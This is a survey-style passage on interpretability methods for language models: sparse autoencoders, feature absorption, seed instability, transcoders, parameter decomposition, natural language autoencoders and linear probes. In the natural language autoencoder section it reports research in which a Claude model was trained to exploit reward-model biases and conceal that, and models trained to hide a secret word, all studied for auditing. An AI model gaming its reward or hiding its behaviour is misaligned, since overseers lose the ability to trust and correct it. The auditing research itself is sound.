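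They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four planted features. When the features were independent, it recovered all four. When one feature, active on 5% of inputs, appeared only together with another, active on 25%, the autoencoder merged the two. With directions of length 1, the merger lowers the average penalty on these two features only from 0.30λ to 0.27λ.

Absorption was weaker when the data was less regular. When the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent stayed weakly active alongside the child, with an activation of about 0.22 instead of 1. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation was 0.67. A BatchTopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but it also absorbed the parent feature, because merging the features frees one active latent to reconstruct something else.

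### Absorption on first letters

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying first letters, because they knew the correct answer for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word. They searched Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent closest to each probe.

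One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. However, it did not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activated instead. This second latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

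Switching off the "short" latent reduced the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 points in the model's token scores, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. Once the researchers had removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the S direction in a latent that most people would have named after the word.

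Chanin and colleagues measured how common this was by looking at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and that effect was at least 1 point larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

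The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses tokens on which several latents share the absorbed feature and tokens on which the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will give its answer. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the first-letter latents, which missed many words at low L0, fired on many words they shouldn't have at high L0.

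Vocabulary projection wouldn't reveal the gap, because the parent latent's decoder direction in the worked example is exactly p. The latent's strongest examples wouldn't reveal it either, because they would all start with S. A curated direction for the same concept would cover "short", because the labels do. The two concepts could therefore look equally coherent but apply to different words.

### Different seeds, different features

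Autoencoders start from random weights, and the features they learn depend partly on those weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. The researchers counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder row and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this test. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

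After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight runs. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict where the latent was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A single run therefore misses features that a person would want to find.

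Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The results depended heavily on the design of the autoencoder:

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
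|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 design is by far the most reproducible, though most researchers have abandoned it because its reconstructions are weaker. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test was easier. It ignored the encoder and used dictionaries half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

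Both groups also found that runs agree less when more latents are active. In the GPT-2 experiment, raising k in TopK from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. Absorption falls as L0 rises, so researchers can't reduce both problems by adjusting L0. A narrower dictionary would reduce both but miss more features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off groups of stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off groups of unstable ones. They switched off four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, which more often concerned phrases or groups of related meanings. Stable latents also had better descriptions on average, so their share of a dictionary can affect how interpretable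 the whole dictionary seems.

### Whether more data helps

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched one in the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% between 5 and 50 million tokens. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's with much less data, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have stopped changing. More data didn't steadily reduce absorption,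 and the autoencoders trained on less data often had less of it than the reference.

This experiment shows how quickly a dictionary approaches one particular reference, but not whether two runs on 500 million tokens would agree with each other. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on smaller and larger samples converge on the same features as the data grows, but only under strong conditions. The training objective must have a single best set of features, apart from their order, and training must find it. Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. They attribute their result to the loss having many local optima, so training can stop at different solutions.

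### Subspaces that recur

Two training runs can learn different latents that still cover the same part of activation space. Suppose many features lie in a single plane. A few latents can cover that plane in many ways, and if none is clearly best, the random seed may determine which directions a run learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on data with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

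Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents as a group occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the unstable subspace from one run accounted for the unstable directions in other runs almost as well as for its own. But the evidence is weaker than in the artificial case, because the unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues say that other mechanisms could produce some of the unstable latents.

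The recurring structure isn't a product of the training method alone. When the same group trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable. They also pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, but making it required several training runs.

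### What each design assumes about concepts

Even without randomness, an autoencoder can find only the kinds of features its encoder can detect. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identified the assumptions built into the main designs.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which means the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary. The design therefore assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. This assumption fails when three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 1.5 includes the second and third, and a threshold of 2.5 includes only the third, so no threshold isolates the second.

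TopK latents compete for k places, so they can separate concepts by angle even when no flat boundary could. Concepts at the same angle remain a problem. Because k is fixed, TopK also suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions, but concepts in language models don't seem to be so uniform. Earlier work found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE for concepts that vary in dimension and have curved boundaries, and report that it finds some concepts that standard designs miss.

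Tests with planted features show how much these assumptions can matter. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, define the *feature recovery rate* as the share of planted features for which some latent points in nearly the same direction. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups, sets a target for how often each group's latents should be active, and adjusts the latents' biases during training to meet it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test from a 2026 version of this work, with 128 planted features and a varying number active on each input. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of them with suitable targets, but only 3.9% with targets that didn't match the data.

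Neither method is reliable if the researcher guesses wrong, and on a real model nobody knows the right guess. How the methods rank also depends on the test. In the 2025 version, which had 4,096 planted features with exactly three active at a time, TopK did about as well as the new method.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the true features are identifiable, meaning that any other dictionary satisfying the same conditions must have essentially the same structure. One condition is that no two features are often active together. With 10,000 features, any pair would have to be active together in far fewer than 1% of the cases where either is active. A parent feature is active every time its child is, so the proof doesn't cover the features that lead to absorption.

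The scale of an autoencoder's input also affects which features it learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied what happens when a model's output matrix stretches some directions 100 times as much as others. An error along the most stretched direction then counts 10,000 times as much in the squared error, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs prioritizes that direction. When they planted features before the stretching, undoing the stretching before training raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they planted the features after the stretching, undoing it lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. The stretched and unstretched data contained the same information, and which worked better depended only on how the researchers had generated the data.

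### Whether there is a right answer

Much of this would matter less if an ideal autoencoder could find the one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and made up of atomic features, meaning that none is a combination of others. They doubt that an autoencoder of any size can find such a list.

Small dictionaries miss some latents and the latents learned vary with the random seed, which suggests that the learned features are neither complete nor unique. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein split into pieces that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents,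 a language model given only descriptions of a latent's pieces identified the latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This shows that many latents can be divided meaningfully, but not that the pieces are the real units. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It was also trained for sparsity, like the first, so its latents may also split or merge the real units. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist.

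One reply is that features can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one practical way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Curated concepts aren't unique either, because the person listing them must also decide whether, for example, capital and small L are one concept or two.

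The reply works for someone who wants to find interesting features or steer a model, because they only need a feature that works. It doesn't help with the more ambitious goal of listing every feature in a model to show, for example, that the model will never lie. For that, the list must be complete, and each feature on it must be active whenever it should be. A latent for lying with a gap like the one at "short" would miss some lies, and its strongest examples wouldn't show which ones.

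## Other ways to find features without labels

A standard sparse autoencoder approximates the activation of one token at one layer by combining a few directions. Researchers have changed every part of this procedure, including the rule for combining directions, the reconstruction target, the length of text each code represents, and the language model itself.

### Older decompositions

Four older methods serve as baselines, and all start from a table of activations with one row per token. *Principal component analysis* finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they explain. *Position* (2025) notes that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder can't reconstruct activations any better.

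Principal component analysis works poorly with superposition. If exactly one of the three directions at 120 degrees is active at a time, each equally often and at strength 1, the variance is ½ in every direction of the plane, so the method cannot single out any pair of axes. It also can return only two directions in a plane, not three.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, then looks for directions along which the values are least like a bell curve. A sparse feature's values are unlike a bell curve because they are zero on most tokens and large on a few. However, standard ICA can't return more components than there are dimensions, so it would miss at least one of the three features. This limit may matter less in practice than it seems, because *ICA Lens* (2026) found ICA competitive with public sparse autoencoders. ICA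 also took less compute to fit and did better than the other lightweight baselines the paper tested.

*K-means* assigns each activation to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. This gives each activation a sparse code with one active latent, always at strength 1. K-means can recover the three directions in the example, but only because the features never occur together. If features can occur in any combination, k-means needs a centre for each combination, which means more than a million centres for 20 independent features.

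*Non-negative matrix factorisation* writes the table of activations as a product of two non-negative tables, one of parts and one of amounts. Parts can be added but not subtracted, which often makes them easy to interpret. The method requires non-negative data, such as the outputs of ReLU neurons, so it doesn't apply directly to the residual stream.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A *transcoder* has an encoder and a decoder like a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a component of the model instead of copying an activation. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

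ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping the code f(x) sparse. Each latent links a pattern in the input to a change in the output. A *skip transcoder* adds a term W_skip x, which models the part of the MLP's computation that a single matrix can approximate.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared the methods on several language models. With the same number of latents and the same reconstruction loss, transcoders generally had higher automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts where it is active. Skip transcoders also damaged the model's predictions less in every case. According to the paper, transcoders are less suited to testing how much information about the input the latents preserve, because a transcoder only needs the information that the component uses.

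*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a model with a known dictionary. Its MLPs compute

y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

so every output is a sparse sum of 8,192 fixed directions, exactly as a sparse autoencoder assumes. The transcoder still did better on every metric, at two sparsity levels and with two other selection rules. This is surprising, since the autoencoder receives y as its input and the transcoder has to predict it. A likely reason is that the transcoder's encoder can learn V_in and select the active directions as the MLP does. The autoencoder has to infer them from their sum, where overlapping directions interfere. In an ordinary MLP many more neurons are active at once, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller.

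Researchers can also replace all of a model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose latents read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of several. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such an analysis explains the replacement model, which may produce the same outputs as the original by a different mechanism. Swapping the features reduces this concern because it changed the original model's answer.

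A *crosscoder*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, shares one dictionary across several layers or models. Its encoder reads all the activations and produces a single code, but each layer or model has its own decoder. For a base model A and a chat model B, a typical loss is

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions of latent i in the two models. If dᵢᴬ has length zero and dᵢᴮ doesn't, chat training appears to have added the feature.

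The penalty can make a feature look new in the chat model even though the base model also has it. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and s in the base model. As with an ordinary L1 penalty, the best fitted strengths are 1 − λ/2 and s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, any feature with a strength of 0.1 or less in the base model gets a fitted strength of zero there, so it looks new in the chat model. Replacing the penalty with a TopK rule avoids this particular error.

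### Decomposing the weights

Activations show what is active on an input and what effect it has, but the features found in them can split into several, and much of their geometry is unexplained. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives these two problems as reasons to look for mechanisms in the weights instead, because training changes the weights directly.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits a model's parameters into components that are trained to add up to the original. Training also keeps each component simple and uses as few as possible on any input. Each component has as many values as the model has parameters, so 1,000 components take 1,000 times the model's memory. The method also depends on a good guess of how many components should be active.

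*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addresses both problems. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. A learned function estimates how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. The output must therefore stay the same when a piece with importance 0 is multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, however the other unimportant pieces are scaled. This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant pieces together, because two pieces that cancel each other out would pass that test. A third method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, looks for directions in parameter space that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples.

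These methods split the model's computation into components, and researchers name each one by looking at the inputs for which the model needs it. Earlier work on a toy transformer recovered induction heads, which are attention components that continue a repeated sequence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models and argues that components meeting all the criteria are strong candidates for the model's true mechanisms. The criteria don't require a component to correspond to anything a person could name.

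### Searching for changes in behaviour

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. They usually choose the behaviour first, then build the vector from contrasting examples. In an unsupervised search, they look for any vector that has a large and coherent effect.

In a small experiment on the chat model Qwen1.5-14B, each of 20 training runs fitted small add-ons to the model's weights. Training rewarded next-token probabilities that differed from the original model's, and also rewarded confident predictions to prevent gibberish. The average change in activations gave a vector for each run. An LLM judged that five of the 20 vectors closely reproduced the effects of their add-ons. Three of these vectors controlled empathy, preachiness and follow-up questions. Another run made the model rude in almost every reply, but its vector did not,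 so the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction.

The results of such a search depend on the prompts, which in this case invited candid talk, such as a conversation between drunk friends at 3 a.m. A steering vector also has no encoder to show when the feature is active. It may cause a behaviour through activations that rarely or never occur in normal use.

### Longer units of text

Autoencoders trained on single tokens learn many features for particular words and punctuation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens instead. Their Mean-Chunk design reconstructs this average. Cross-Chunk uses the average μ_A of one chunk to predict the average μ_B of its neighbour in the same document, and the reverse:

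L = ½(‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

Neighbouring passages often share a topic but not their exact wording, so this loss should favour features that represent topics. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines the two objectives.

Wang and colleagues compared these designs with two token-level autoencoders, BatchTopK and Temporal, on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Temporal encouraged neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. All five designs used the same billion tokens of text, 65,536 latents and an average of 128 active latents per input.

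| Test | Chunk-level result | Token-level result |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a high-level meaning | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Correct neighbouring passage among the top five, with little shared wording | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |
| Passages with backtracking detected after removal of words such as "wait" | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both) |

A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. Even with Mean-Chunk, nearly two-thirds of latents did not meet this standard. The retrieval result is weaker evidence than it seems, because finding a neighbouring passage is similar to what Cross-Chunk was trained to do. Temporal did best on the original reasoning passages, which still contained the cue words.

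Averaging also hides brief features. A feature active on one token of a 512-token chunk contributes only 1/512 of its strength to the average, and the code doesn't record which token it was on. The right chunk length therefore depends on the feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents early work on a related design that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

### Prototypes trained into the model

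Researchers can also build a dictionary of features into the language model itself. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models to pass information through sparse "codebooks", whose entries were interpretable and could be used to steer the output. In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) trained language models from scratch with a dictionary layer before the output matrix.

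PRISM compares the final activation h with each of its learned vectors, called *prototypes*, by cosine similarity. It keeps the k highest positive similarities a and writes

h = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

where r is whatever the active prototypes leave out. As in Steerling-8B, also from Guide Labs, every token score is then an exact sum of separate contributions.

PRISM models are trained to predict the next token accurately and to keep the remainder small. Two further losses pull each prototype towards its nearest activation in the batch and each activation towards its nearest prototype. These losses resemble k-means and tie every prototype to passages in the training data. A language model then names each prototype from those passages and the tokens it promotes, so the concepts are discovered rather than curated. In the largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, about 35%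 of the prototypes represented word forms, 20% grammar, and 7% medicine and biology. The PRISM models stayed within 5% of comparable ordinary models on prediction loss and benchmarks.

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the two clustering losses in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Without these losses, the layer is an ordinary sparse dictionary. Adding them raised the prediction loss only from 1.2435 to 1.2513, while the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest activation rose from 0.179 to 0.987. The losses directly reward this similarity, so the increase was expected. A more informative result is that the correct next token's average rank in the active prototypes' token lists, weighted by each prototype's contribution, improved from 61.6 to 15.4. In one sentence about a cake, the most important prototype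 promoted "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the clustering losses, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well, with an average similarity of at most 0.473. Ley and colleagues also trained separate sparse autoencoders on the final activations of three models. Replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.262 for PRISM, 0.332 for the version without clustering and 0.470 for an ordinary model. Training with prototypes therefore seems to make the activations easier to decompose.

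PRISM can't explain an existing model, and its prototypes describe only the last step before the output. A prototype that resembles a whole activation may also combine several features that often occur together. Such a prototype helps in finding similar training passages but not in separating the features.

### Descriptions in plain language

In 2026, several groups replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description, z. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and produces an activation, R(z). Training minimises

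‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The resulting autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

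The descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model switched to Russian, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier trained this model to exploit known biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente's team trained both tools on the same layer with generic text and gave them to AI agents that audited the model. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access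 to the training data, but the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the biases from its training documents.

Good reconstruction is poor evidence that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although an LLM judge rated 99.3% of the second's claims implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Both autoencoders usually named the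 last token correctly, which may be enough to produce much of the reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more reliable, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

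The descriptions can still carry useful information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. With longer training, reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became less informative about historical periods and mathematical methods. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

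Other readouts need more guidance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the unprompted method with an *activation oracle*, which answers a question about an activation, so someone must know what to ask. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. This method recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one, but didn't match the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely.

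A natural language autoencoder helps people discover features, but it gives a new description for every activation rather than a fixed list of directions with strengths that can be compared across texts. Researchers can obtain a direction by editing a description and subtracting R(z) for the original from R(z) for the edited version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and the resulting vector changed the end of a rhyme about half the time. A claim in a description is best treated as a hypothesis, which becomes a discovered concept once researchers have found a direction for it and tested it. Activation oracles are closer to the curated route, because researchers name the concept in their question.

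### Assumptions and results compared

| Method | What it assumes | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Important directions are perpendicular and have high variance | At most one direction per dimension |
| Independent components | Features are independent and not bell-shaped | At most one direction per dimension |
| K-means | One pattern describes each activation | Cluster centres |
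| Non-negative factorisation | Non-negative parts add up without cancelling | Additive parts |
| Transcoder | A few latents can imitate a component | Links from input patterns to output directions |
| Crosscoder | Layers or models share features | Matched directions in each layer or model |
| Parameter decomposition | Each input needs only a few simple parts of the weights | Pieces of computation and the inputs that need them |
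| Steering-vector search | Distinct behaviours correspond to directions | Directions that change output, without a measure of when they are active |
| Chunk-level autoencoder | Important features persist across a passage | Directions with one strength per passage |
| PRISM | Final activations resemble mixtures of a few recurring patterns | Prototypes tied to training passages and token scores |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text that can rebuild an activation also describes it | Readable hypotheses about single activations |

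## How curated concepts are made

The methods described so far find directions first and name them later. With a curated concept, researchers know from the start what the direction is supposed to represent, but they still have to check that it does and that the model uses it.

### Probes and differences in means

Let x be an activation and y its label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

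p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that p is high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones. The direction of w then serves as the concept's direction. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of such methods on linguistic tasks, compares the probe with several alternatives, including the difference in means:

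d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations over the positive and negative examples. This direction needs no training.

The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose British spelling adds c = (1, 0) to an activation and formal writing adds g = (0.6, 0.8). Four texts cover every combination:

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
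| American, informal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| American, formal | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| British, informal | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| British, formal | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The British texts average (1.3, 0.4) and the American ones (0.3, 0.4), so the difference in means is (1, 0), which is c. When a straight boundary can separate the two groups perfectly, a probe trained for long enough instead approaches the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (0.8, −0.6), where the gap is 0.8, compared with 0.4 along c.

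The probe is the better detector, because formality no longer affects its score. But its direction equals 1.25c − 0.75g, so adding it to an activation would make the text less formal as well as more British. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this weakness of probes and recommends the difference in means for finding a feature's direction.

The difference in means also has a weakness, because it depends on balanced examples. If three-quarters of the British texts but only a quarter of the American ones were formal, the difference in means would be c + ½g, or (1.3, 0.4), a mixture of spelling and formality. The probe would still approach (0.8, −0.6).

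### Accuracy and influence on the output

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction by using them to change a model's answers. They built truth directions from statements about which country a city is in, then added or subtracted them while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the answers didn't change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

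In LLaMA-2-13B, the probe direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false. The difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both directions classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in means largely lost its advantage, scoring 0.58 and 0.89 against the probe's 0.55 and 0.99.

However, a direction can change answers about truth without representing truth. In the smaller model, a difference in means between likely and unlikely text, computed without reference to truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because likelihood and truth almost coincide in the Spanish statements.

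Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can have no influence at all. They studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by ordinary regression. If the activations are split into principal components, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight. One with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance and variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. Setting λ/n to 0.1 reduces the first weight to about 0.01 and the second only to 0.91.

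To test the probes on Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues took the part of the model's activation for one person that lay along the probe's direction and replaced it with the same part for another person. They measured the squared error between the model's predicted decade of birth and the second person's. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained specifically to change the output.

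Testing on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small artificial model, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on held-out examples but had almost no effect on the output.

The formula also connects the two methods. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and for yes-or-no labels the covariance direction is the difference in means. This may partly explain why differences in means often steer well, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found. But steering by birth year got worse once λ was too large, so the covariance direction isn't always the best. The theory also covers only regression on numbers, whereas most probes are classifiers.

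Different directions can classify equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to use. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes sorted a model's failures on medical tasks into three types with 51.2% accuracy, and directions from contrasting examples did so with 51.5%. The cosine similarity between the probe directions and the directions from contrasting examples was only 0.23 to 0.54.

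A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit many labels by chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same kind of probe on random labels and checked how much better it did on the real ones. The paper adds a second baseline, the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of examples. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, so its failure is hard to interpret. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

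*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two tests that can show more than a successful probe does. The first is to remove the information the probe detects. If the model then does worse on a task, it was using that information. The second is to change the model's internal state so that the probe's reading moves towards the correct value. If the model then does better, a wrong internal value had been causing errors. In an older kind of language model, for example, grammar improved when researchers corrected the internal record of whether the subject was singular or plural.

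### Forcing predictions through concepts

A probe works on a finished model, which may not use the concept. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the prediction has to pass through the labelled concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this on knee x-rays. One network, g, predicted ten medical concepts from the image, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, f, graded the arthritis from those predictions alone:

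ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

If the model mistakes a blemish on the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and get a new grade. Researchers can train f and g separately or one after the other, or train them together on

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_concept(g(x), c)

where c holds the true concept labels and λ sets how much they count.

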